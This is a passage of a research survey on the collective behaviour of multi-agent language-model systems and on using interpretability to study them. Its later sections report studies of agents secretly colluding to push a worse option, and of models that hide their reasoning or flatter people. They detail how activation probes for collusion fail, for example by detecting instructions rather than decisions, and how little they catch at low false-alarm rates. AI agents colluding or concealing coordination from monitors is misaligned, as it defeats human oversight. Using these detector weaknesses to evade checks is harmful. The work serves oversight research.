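In an ordinary election, the rule, the counting code and the totals should be public, and individual ballots should be secret. Totals from very small groups need more care, because a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. Some cryptographic voting systems let people check that the count includes their ballot without letting them prove to anyone else how they voted.

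Community Notes can't follow this model completely. The bridging algorithm needs a record of who rated which notes, so outsiders can't rerun it from totals alone, and they would struggle to spot coordinated rating. One compromise would be to give the full records to several independent auditors and publish less detailed data for everyone else. The public would then have to trust the auditors, which would be a loss because anyone can currently check the system.

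After the ballot itself, the case for privacy is strongest for early deliberation, because people need to be able to suggest a bad idea, ask a basic question or change their minds. A committee could keep those discussions private and publish its final reasons, the evidence it used and, later, how the decision turned out. Only delaying publication of the discussions may not be enough, since the Federal Reserve's newer members became more cautious even though nobody outside would read their words for five years.

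## Can a group of AI agents be analysed the way a neural network is?

Researchers can reset AI agents between runs, so they can patch a group of agents much as they patch a neural network. Pavlova and Tanaka built the Flag Game to test how well this works.

### How the Flag Game works

A program hides one of 28 flags and shows each agent a random rectangle covering a sixteenth of it. Some fragments identify the country and others fit several. For example, a red and white fragment of Yemen's flag could also come from Austria's, while a fragment with black in it rules Austria out. Each agent first guesses the country alone. The group then communicates under one of three protocols:

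- **Pairwise:** one random agent at a time sends a message to another, which remembers up to eight messages.
- **Broadcast:** in every round all the agents report their guesses, and everyone sees all the reports.
- **Manager:** the agents report to an extra agent that sees no part of the flag. This manager announces an answer each round, and the others see it.

The researchers can vary the protocol, the number of agents, the mix of AI models, how far agents are told to trust other agents, and whether messages include a reason. Most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.4.

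Under the manager protocol, accuracy is how often the manager is right. Under the other two, it is the share of agents who name the right country at the end, and each group's result is also classed as correct consensus, wrong consensus, polarisation or fragmentation. A group reaches consensus if at least 85% of its agents name the same country. Without a consensus, the group is polarised if two or more countries are each named by at least 25% of agents, and fragmented otherwise.

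These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so Pavlova and Tanaka tried 30 combinations. The ranges below show how much the results for pairwise groups of GPT-4o agents varied with the cut-offs.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

As groups grow, they stop agreeing on a wrong answer and start splitting between the right country and another plausible one. In one run with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes. Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents.

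That peak is easy to misread because accuracy here is the share of individual agents that choose the right country. A group that splits 65 to 35 in favour of the right country scores only 0.65, but a majority vote would still give the right answer. So someone who plans to take a vote has no clear reason to stop at 16 agents. Pavlova and Tanaka also consider polarisation less dangerous than wrong consensus, because a group that has entirely accepted a falsehood has nothing left to correct itself with.

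### Instructions, mixed teams and managers

In broadcast groups of eight, the researchers varied whether agents were told to treat other agents' guesses as weak or strong evidence, with settings in between. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.81 as the instruction got stronger, although the agents saw the same kind of reports throughout. In pairwise groups, accuracy peaked before the strongest setting and then fell, probably because an agent that hears from one speaker at a time can come to rely on a mistaken one.

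The best broadcast teams mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Working alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the fragment it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the fragment ruled out.

The models also responded differently to other agents. The researchers gave single agents a fixed fragment and eight invented messages, some naming the right country and some a wrong one. When several countries fitted the fragment, GPT-5.4 often considered countries that no message had mentioned, whereas GPT-4o mostly chose between the two in the messages. When only one country fitted, both models stuck with it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed as the wrong messages accumulated. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 help mixed teams find evidence that a uniform team would miss. This is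 plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

Neither model was better in every role. All-GPT-4o teams did better than all-GPT-5.4 teams in pairwise exchange but worse in broadcast. As managers, GPT-5.4 agents reached an accuracy of 0.57 and GPT-4o agents about 0.48. A developer who tested the models only in isolation would have had little basis for assigning these roles.

### Tracing one agent's influence

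To predict which agent matters most, Pavlova and Tanaka multiply two numbers:

influence score = accuracy gain × speed of spread

The accuracy gain is how much more often an agent, working alone, names the right country after the researchers give it a more informative fragment. The speed of spread depends on the message schedule. For each other agent, the researchers count the messages the whole group sends until news from the first agent could reach it, directly or through others. They divide the group's size by each count and average the results. In a group of eight, an agent that the news could reach by the 4th message counts as 8/4 = 2 in this average, and one that it could reach only by the 16th counts as 0.5.

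The researchers tested the score on eight agents looking at fragments of Germany's flag. When asked alone, two agents already answered "Germany" every time, and the other six never did. One informative fragment produced the answer "Germany" in all ten trials, so the accuracy gain was the same for all six, and their scores differed only because of the schedule. The researchers then gave the fragment to one agent at a time and replayed the game.

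| Agent | Influence score | Rise in group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A4 | 1.81 | 75 points |
| A7 | 1.19 | 63 points |
| A2 | 1.01 | 13 points |
| A6 | 0.64 | 13 points |
| A0 | 0.47 | 50 points |
| A3 | 0.46 | 13 points |

The score correctly picked out the two most influential agents, and patching A4 raised the group's accuracy from 25% to 100%. The rest of the ranking is less convincing, since A0 had one of the lowest scores but the third-largest effect. A rise of 13 points means one more agent out of eight answered correctly, so patching A2, A6 or A3 may have changed only that agent's own answer. Each result comes from one game, so luck could explain some of the mismatch.

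Patching has less effect on larger groups. Giving the informative fragment to one eighth of the agents raised accuracy by an average of 40 points in groups of 8 but only about 17 points in groups of 128. If every patched agent went from wrong to right, those agents alone would account for 12.5 points of each rise, and the effect on the other agents would have fallen from 27.5 points to about 4.5. In the larger groups, patching still changed the agents who received the fragment, but they persuaded few of the others.

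### Why large groups split

Since patching explains less as groups grow, Pavlova and Tanaka also developed a statistical model of the whole population that doesn't follow each agent. It reduces the game to two countries, the true one and a rival. Each agent independently draws a fragment that points firmly to the true country, points firmly to the rival, or leaves the agent uncertain. In the main version, the first two outcomes have probabilities 0.2925 and 0.1575. Agents with firm evidence never change their minds, and uncertain agents copy what they hear.

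The chance that no agent in a group of *N* has firm evidence for the truth is (1 − 0.2925)ᴺ, and the chance that none has firm evidence for the rival is (1 − 0.1575)ᴺ.

| Agents | No evidence for the truth | No evidence for the rival | Evidence for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.93 |
| 32 | below 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Small groups often agree on the wrong country because they lack the evidence to correct the mistake. About 16% of groups of four have evidence for the rival country and none for the true one, so the uncertain agents all adopt the rival by copying. Another 9% have no firm evidence, and copying leads them to agree on one country largely by chance.

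Larger groups almost always contain firm believers on both sides. Neither side can convert the other, and both keep persuading the uncertain agents, so the group can't become unanimous. Let *x* be the share of uncertain agents who currently name the true country. Then

rate of change of *x* = *q*ₜ*f*ₜ(1 − *x*) − *q*ᵣ*f*ᵣ*x* + (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵣ)*f*₀*x*(1 − *x*)

Here *f*ₜ, *f*ᵣ and *f*₀ are the shares of the group with firm evidence for the true country, for the rival and for neither. An uncertain agent accepts a message naming the true country with probability *q*ₜ and one naming the rival with probability *q*ᵣ. The first term covers uncertain agents persuaded by firm believers in the true country, the second those persuaded by firm believers in the rival, and the third uncertain agents copying one another.

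If uncertain agents accept both messages equally readily, the third term disappears and *x* settles at *f*ₜ/(*f*ₜ + *f*ᵣ), which is 0.65 in a large group. Pavlova and Tanaka assume that these agents are about 1.35 times as likely to accept the truth as the rival message. Then *x* settles near 0.78, and about 72% of the whole group names the true country. This is below the 85% needed for consensus and leaves the rival with more than 25%, so the group is polarised. Random swings around this balance are about a third as large with 128 agents as with 16, so a large group is less likely to drift into agreement.

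The model explains the split better than the peak in accuracy. With equal acceptance, the expected share of agents who are right rises from 0.64 in groups of four to 0.65 in larger ones and never falls. The researchers get a peak only when they feed in the mix of evidence measured in each experimental run, and it then comes at 32 agents instead of 16. They also chose the total amount of firm evidence and the bias towards the truth to make the model resemble the experiment, so the match supports the model less than a prediction made in advance would.

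### Groups with no right answer

In other experiments, large groups of agents do agree. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), GPT-4o agents played a naming game, in which agents exchange labels for the same thing and no label is correct. Groups of 8 choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" settled on different words in different runs, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

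An agent that is equally drawn to both words still has to say one, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. In a small group, a few such choices can decide the result, a process Tanaka calls "memetic drift". In a large group they tend to cancel out, and even a weak shared preference wins. Drift also matters less when each message contains several samples of the speaker's opinion, and more when listeners change their beliefs a lot after each message.

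Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the group size at which the winning word becomes certain ranges from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the pair of words. To simulate such large groups, they recorded each model's response probabilities for every possible memory and sampled from them. The winning word can differ from the one agents prefer on their own. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

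The results probably differ from those of the Flag Game because players in a naming game have no private evidence that would make them keep a minority view. Predicting whether a large group will agree therefore requires knowing whether some members have reasons not to change their views.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions. In groups of 50, one random agent at a time saw what all the others thought and chose between two positions. If *m* is the share of agents backing the first position minus the share backing the second, the chance of choosing the first was close to

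P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning. The same curve fitted nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

A group stops changing, on average, when *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). If β is above 1 and the leaning *h* is weak enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side, so a group can get stuck on the side its members would not otherwise choose. With β = 2, this can happen when *h* is between about −0.27 and 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested the predicted boundary by starting groups with 95% of their agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary largely separated the groups that stayed there from those that moved back. This is stronger evidence than the Flag Game's model offers, because the researchers estimated β and *h* from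 individual agents' choices and used them to predict what groups would do.

### Predicting more than 10,000 communities

In these opinion groups, every agent saw everyone else. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) connected agents in a network instead. They ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. The agents in each community exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. Each agent had its own expertise or personality. Its instructions described each neighbour as someone it tended to agree with (a friendly tie) or disagree with (an unfriendly tie).

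The researchers adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Each opinion is +1 or −1, and the chance that an agent's next opinion is +1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*g* + *aF* + *bU*)))

where *g* is the agent's own leaning, *F* is the sum of its friendly neighbours' opinions and *U* is the sum of its unfriendly neighbours' opinions. Suppose *g* is 0, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. If two friendly neighbours hold +1 and one unfriendly neighbour holds −1, the total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 82%.

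Across the models and question types, the fitted value of *a* was between 0.99 and 3.03. *b* was usually positive but never above 0.73, so most agents moved slightly towards neighbours they supposedly disagreed with. Unfriendly ties were therefore too weak to keep two camps apart, which helps explain why communities tended towards consensus. The fitted rule also put all the communities below a "critical temperature", where temperature means the randomness in agents' choices. Below this level, neighbours influence one another strongly enough to turn an undecided group into a committed one.

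El and colleagues tested the rule on questions it had not been fitted to. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents who switch and agents who don't, so always predicting "no change" scores 50. The rule scored between 75 and 86 for the next round. When it had to predict all eight rounds from only the initial opinions, it scored between 61 and 77. It also worked on types of network that were not in the data used to fit it.

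The researchers then fitted the rule to a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In predicting the next round, it scored 81.9 on political statements and 80.0 on mathematics problems. These are good scores for so simple a rule, but other methods sometimes predicted better. Over all eight rounds of the mathematics problems, the fitted rule scored 67.4, while a rule based only on the group's average opinion, without the network, scored 70.9. On new networks of Qwen agents, the fitted rule's ordinary accuracy on political statements was 71.9%, while assuming that the agents would keep their initial opinions gave 74.8%.

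The rule is better at forecasting the overall pattern across many communities than the outcome in any one of them. It predicted the share of communities that would converge, stay split or switch majorities to within about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. But when the researchers ran the same community four times, with the same agents, question and network, the runs often ended in different categories, so no forecast based on those starting conditions could have got every run right.

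On mathematics problems, more communities moved from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse, and neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. Those neighbours may have given better reasons, but the rule ignores the content of messages, so it can't be used to test that explanation.

On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. The table shows the share of communities with a right-leaning majority.

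| Model | Before discussion | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 53% | slightly lower |

GPT-4o-mini communities started on the left and still moved right, so discussion did more than exaggerate the initial majority. But the comparison covers only 12 statements, and the researchers chose those on which the agents' answers varied most, because discussion has little effect on settled answers. The drift may be smaller, or absent, on questions where the answers vary less.

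### Is the group more than a collection of agents?

A statistical rule can predict opinions without showing whether agents are coordinating. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for coordination among ten GPT-4.1 agents that could not communicate. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better by taking different roles.

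The main idea is synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose someone tosses two coins and wants to know whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both settles the question. One of Riedl's tests calculates

*I*(group now; group next) − Σₖ *I*(agent *k* now; group next)

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. "Group" is the total's distance from the target, and the sum covers every agent. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. The test can miss synergy when agents duplicate one another, because it then subtracts the same information several times. Two further tests therefore look at pairs and trios of agents. Riedl also compared the results with shuffled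 data, which broke the links between agents or between moments in time.

Across 600 groups, the pooled evidence for synergy was very strong. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and about 5% would pass a well-calibrated test by chance if there were no synergy. The method may be useful for comparing large sets of groups, but it can't show that a particular team is coordinating.

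A third of the groups received only the rules, a third also received personalities, and a third received personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The instruction produced more distinct roles and more predictable groups, but success rates did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted success on its own, though groups with both did better. This fits the idea that a good team needs a shared aim and different contributions. However, Riedl used a single task, and the tests mostly examined pairs of agents, so they could miss coordination among three or more. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that such claims should rest on measures of this kind.

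### Reading what the agents write

None of these measures uses the content of the agents' messages. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that this content makes groups of AI agents unusually easy to study. Each agent is complex, but the agents communicate in ordinary language, so an observer can read what they say to each other and ask them questions. The paper lists six channels of evidence.

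| Channel | What the observer examines |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | How outputs vary with inputs |
| Attributional | Which inputs or internal parts are responsible for an output |
| Concept-based | Which concepts appear in a model's activations |
| Mechanistic | Which circuits carry out a computation |
| Agentic | An agent's written reasoning and its answers to questions |
| Stigmergic | Files, tool use and other traces in the shared environment |

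The last two are especially useful for groups. TerraLingua is a simulated society whose agents have limited resources and finite lives. An observer agent called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from its records and the objects its members leave behind.

Readable messages can still mislead. Najarro and colleagues warn that a model may hide its reasoning or tell people what they want to hear, and they recommend checking its explanations against other channels. Even when agents are honest, their messages may not show why they changed their minds. In the Flag Game, an agent that switches its answer to France just after hearing "France" may have copied the speaker or reconsidered its own fragment. Pavlova and Tanaka treat such switches only as possible routes of influence and use patching to test what caused them.

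### From test groups to deployed agents

Pavlova and Tanaka compare the Flag Game to a laboratory organism, whose biology suggests ideas about the human body but doesn't apply to it directly. They say their results may depend on the flags, prompts, memory format and protocol, and that they tested only a small range of models. Even so, the experiments cost about $25,000 in model usage fees.

Some of the methods would be hard to use outside a laboratory. To calculate an influence score, the researchers had to know the right answer and the full message schedule. A company whose agents are looking for the cause of a software fault doesn't know the answer in advance, and the agents may decide whom to contact. The score could still help with an investigation once the cause is known, if the company has kept the messages, the exact model versions and a record of what each agent had seen.

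The Flag Game's statistical model also assumes that each agent draws its evidence independently, but deployed agents often read the same files. If 128 agents all rely on one misleading document, they have one piece of evidence between them, and may agree on a wrong answer as readily as a small group in the model. Counting independent sources would then be more informative than counting agents.

The communities in *Physics of Agents* had fixed networks, two possible answers and no memory beyond the latest messages. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, the agents created their own central message board. Pavlova and Tanaka expect patching to be more informative in centralised groups like that one, and before many more agents join. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it comes from an incident that nobody can replay under controlled conditions.

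El and colleagues' rule predicts what happens when nobody interferes. They leave to future work the more basic test of whether it also predicts what happens when someone cuts a link or changes a message. Researchers could try this with a team of coding agents working on faults whose causes are already known. They would fit the rule to ordinary runs, use it to predict which link matters most, and then replay the work without that link. If cutting a random link had just as much effect, the rule would forecast the team's decisions but not explain how the team makes them.

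## What does looking inside individual AI models tell us about the group?

In the experiments so far, researchers changed what AI agents saw or heard and recorded what the agents wrote, without looking inside the models. But an agent is a neural network, so anyone who runs the model can read its activations while the group is talking. The activations might reveal coordination that the messages don't, if researchers can interpret them.

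### How well can researchers read one model?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have scaled back their ambitions for interpretability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

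The need for such work is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The three main approaches in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still rely on observing behaviour. One of the company's tests checks whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

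Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce that word, now or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Applied to new activations, the lens gives a short list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

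When the researchers suppressed these activations, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, which is good evidence that it uses them. But the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary item, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will become a useful tool for auditors, but says it may not help in a particular investigation and that basically no existing technique is reliable enough to guarantee that it will.

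Explaining a whole behaviour is harder than spotting a concept. Aghzal and colleagues tried adjusting many sets of components in the web agent that invented actions. Adjusting the best set fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, which suggests that the cause was spread across much of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits traced through individual neurons can be as small as those traced through features extracted by a second, specially trained network. This could make tracing simpler, but a widely spread cause would still involve many components.

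### Testing a group for collusion

Researchers have mostly used these tools on groups to look for collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark in which committees of four agents choose between two options. In half the runs, two members receive private instructions to push the worse option and can talk privately beforehand. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of colluding and honest agents, then used it to give each agent in a new group a suspicion score. They combined the four scores to test whether any subgroup was colluding.

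There are several reasonable ways to combine the scores. Suppose honest agents usually score around 0, and compare two groups.

| | Agents' scores | Highest score | Top two's average minus bottom two's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Group B | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

Group A looks more suspicious when judged by the highest score, but Group B looks more suspicious when the top two scores are compared with the bottom two. The best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations show it, and a monitor knows neither in advance. A uniformly most powerful test would catch at least as many cases as any other test with the same false alarm rate, regardless of how many agents collude or how strongly their activations show it. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for this problem and doubt that one exists.

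One study tested five methods on four open models. In a card game not used for training, in which two agents coordinated covertly, the best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. On a more varied set of tasks, including code review and news editing, the best scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, and the best method varied by model.

The alarms would work less well in practice than those scores make it seem. When the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest groups, the best method caught 38% of the collusion in the varied tasks. If a company ran 10,000 groups and 10 of them colluded, that method would catch about four and falsely flag about 100 honest groups. Collusion in the varied tasks was harder to detect in larger groups, and the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64 when two of eight agents colluded. They still scored almost perfectly on the card game.

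In a further experiment, two agents reviewed each other's work without being told to collude. A software fault cut their messages short, so they couldn't check the work properly, but they sometimes approved it anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the probes transfer, but it isn't a clear failure either. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly without colluding. If so, a probe for deliberate collusion should have found nothing.

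All of this requires access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents has that access, but when agents from several companies work together, perhaps no one does.

### What were the probes detecting?

Suppose a building firm secretly writes to Ada and Emil, asking them to push the town committee towards the bridge. Ada agrees and Emil throws the letter away. Someone who searches the members' post will find two letters and may wrongly conclude that both are colluding.

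Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found much the same flaw in collusion probes. In earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

They reused NARCBench's committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, and added agents who refused to collude. The refusers received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. A probe trained by the published method could not tell refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. They also rebuilt a different published detector, which looks for unusual activations. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

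One remedy is to include refusers among the honest examples in training. The resulting probe separated the two kinds of agent perfectly, but it could have relied on the sentence about refusing. To test this, the researchers deleted the instruction, the private messages and that sentence from the text the model had read, kept the agents' own public messages, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The same test gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80 on code review and with two other models, so the instruction accounted for much of the signal there too. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on agents without their instructions.

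To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices can't use the instructions to tell joiners from refusers. It scored 0.98 at separating the two groups in new scenarios, and 0.73 on the earlier comparison between colluders and refusers with the instruction deleted.

| Comparison | What a probe could be detecting | AUROC |
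|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, published method | Refusal sentence, goal or decision | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, probe trained with refusers | Refusal sentence, goal or decision | 1.00 |
| Same probe, instruction deleted | Only what the agents wrote | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices, instruction deleted | Only what the agents wrote | 0.73 |
| Free choice, joiners and refusers | Decision | 0.98 |

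So the activations contain some trace of what an agent decided, but too little for a reliable alarm. When set to raise false alarms in 1% of honest groups, the best version of the free-choice probe caught 45% of attempts, and training it on more examples of agents who joined didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents who coordinated privately for honest reasons, so it may partly detect agreement rather than a decision to deceive.

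The timing of a test can also inflate its result. If researchers count collusion as successful when the colluders vote for their chosen option, a test run after the vote can identify collusion from the vote itself. A rule that checked only for such votes, without using a model, scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored groups before the vote and included failed attempts.

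A reading from an agent's activations can thus reflect what someone told the agent, what it decided, or what the group has already done. Which of these matters depends on the purpose. An operator will want to know if an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input, even if the agent refuses to follow it. But someone deciding which agents were responsible for a bad outcome needs evidence of what they decided, because a detector of instructions would also implicate agents that refused.

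Looking inside the models is still worthwhile because in 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from agents' public positions caught only 5% of all attempts, so analyzing those positions more cleverly would not have helped much.

The probes also respond to more than the wording of an instruction. In another experiment, the researchers trained the goal into some agents' weights, using colluders' replies with the instructions removed. No prompt in the new committees mentioned collusion. The probe trained with refusers still separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that this probe mostly detects a goal an agent holds and has not refused. It might instead detect traces of the colluders' style, which the training could also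 have passed on. The alarm needed a new threshold, because the old one flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies.

It is unclear whether any of this works for collusion that agents develop by themselves. On published episodes of that kind, the probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. The agents in the work-review experiment were far less open, at least in their written justifications and reflections. A judge model found stated coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds that Rose and colleagues counted as collusive.

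### From a warning to an explanation

Even a perfect collusion alarm wouldn't explain how the group reached its decision. Lee and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that researchers should trace group behaviour to particular components inside the agents and record the result on a "mechanism card". Each card would contain:

- the components involved, with evidence that they cause the behaviour
- a diagram of how information passes between agents
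- predictions that others can test
- the best places to intervene
- the results of trying those interventions

In one hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum and persuade each other to do it. Researchers trace this to a component that copies the last harmful word from the other agent's message. They steer the model to weaken the copying, and the same discussion no longer ends in exclusion. If steering worked, researchers could retrain only the components responsible and check that the agents still cooperated in useful ways.

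This format is sensible because it links what happens between agents to what happens inside them and requires researchers to make predictions. But Lee and colleagues report no experiments, and their example assumes that one component is mainly responsible for the behaviour, which was not true of the web agent's failures. The input that mattered also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its record of past actions when Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of options. Even one agent's card might therefore need several entries for the same behaviour, and a group's card would also need to cover the different routes by which a message can spread.

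Mohsin and Rahman have produced something like the first entry on a card. They erased the direction their probe used from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, whereas the rate was 43% when they erased a random direction. So the models use this direction when they collude. But adding it to the activations of models that refused did not make them collude, so it is only part of the cause. The experiment also doesn't show how one colluder's activations affect another's, which is the part of the card that concerns the group.

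### Is one model already a group?

Some researchers describe a single mind as a kind of group. In global workspace theory, an influential account of the brain, many specialised processes run separately and compete to post information to a shared workspace that all of them can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time, like a committee noticeboard with room for a few notes.

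Gurnee and colleagues found part of this arrangement in language models. The activations that the Jacobian lens reads have limited capacity, and more of the network's components read from and write to them than is usual. But the researchers found no clearly separate processes that could count as members of a group, and they don't claim that the models fit the whole theory.

The researchers found signs of more than one perspective at once. When a model played a character other than Claude, the lens could show "fictional" during the character's lines. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared internally. So an agent that argues for the bridge because its role requires it may also have an internal reaction to that role that its messages alone would not reveal. It seems premature to call this reaction a second participant. Better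 evidence would be two separable processes that each change their output when researchers alter only the other one.

### Properties that no member has

Some group properties, such as Condorcet's cycle and the polarisation of a group of agents, are by definition absent from every member. It is much harder to show that the cause of a group's behaviour is missing from the members, because researchers may have failed to find it there.

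Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used the Jacobian lens to look for what colluding agents have in common. They applied it to committees of four DeepSeek agents, just before each agent replied. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared a concept related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse that neither honest agent had. Only 4 of 50 honest runs had a pair of agents that shared such a concept when the other two lacked it.

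They then built a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It searches for the pair of agents whose internal concepts overlap most with each other and least with everyone else's. Across four models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the committee tasks, but only 0.519 on tasks in which agents had different jobs, where two honest reviewers, for instance, share concepts that a developer doesn't. In a group of four, it can divide the agents into two pairs but can't identify which pair is colluding.

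This detector compares agents, but its signal may still come from each agent separately. Two agents that read the same secret instruction would probably share these concepts even if they never exchanged a message. Molinari and Bettineschi compared colluders with the same agents under honest instructions, so they changed the instruction and the collusion together. A pair of agents that received the secret instruction and refused to follow it would be a better comparison. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe flagged every "colluder" that had no partner, so its signal can't have depended on a group.

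A stronger hint comes from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Rose and colleagues tested. In the card game, the three methods that used only the agents' suspicion scores had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, while a method that measured the similarity between the agents' activations had an AUROC of 0.99. Comparing the agents therefore captured information that their scores had lost. But each score reduces thousands of activations to one number, and a better probe might have found the same information in a single agent.

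Showing that no member already had the property would take two kinds of evidence. First, researchers would run several detectors on each agent's full activations and check that the combined readings could not predict what new groups would do. They would do this before the agents received any messages, because after a discussion every agent carries traces of what the others said. Second, they would keep the agents, instructions and evidence the same and change only which agents hear from which. If the behaviour reliably appeared with one set of links and disappeared with another, the links would be part of its cause, even if the detectors had missed something.

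For collusion, the equivalent test is to remove a message and see whether the harmful action still happens. Rose and colleagues included this condition in their first definition of collusion, then dropped it because a monitor usually can't rerun a conversation. But their own committees can be rerun, and patching messages in them, as in the Flag Game, would show which detected groups were acting on what their members told each other.

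## If every member is aligned, is the group aligned?

Suppose Ada and Ben each run a bakery in the same town, and each has an AI agent that decides whether to advertise. If neither advertises, each bakery makes a profit of $10,000 a month. Advertising costs $3,000 a month. A bakery that advertises alone takes $5,000 of the other's profit, but if both advertise, the effects cancel out.

| | Ben's agent doesn't advertise | Ben's agent advertises |
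|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent doesn't advertise | Ada $10,000, Ben $10,000 | Ada $5,000, Ben $12,000 |
| Ada's agent advertises | Ada $12,000, Ben $5,000 | Ada $7,000, Ben $7,000 |

Ada's agent makes her $2,000 more by advertising, whatever Ben's agent does, and the same is true for Ben. So both advertise, and each baker ends up $3,000 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent already serves its own user faithfully, so making the agents more faithful wouldn't help.

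An agreement between the bakers would help. If advertising carried a fine of more than $2,000, neither agent would have a reason to advertise. But a similar agreement could keep the price of bread high, which would suit Ada and Ben and hurt their customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict, collusion and miscoordination as separate kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together despite having compatible goals. One of the paper's case studies is algorithmic collusion in Germany's retail petrol market.

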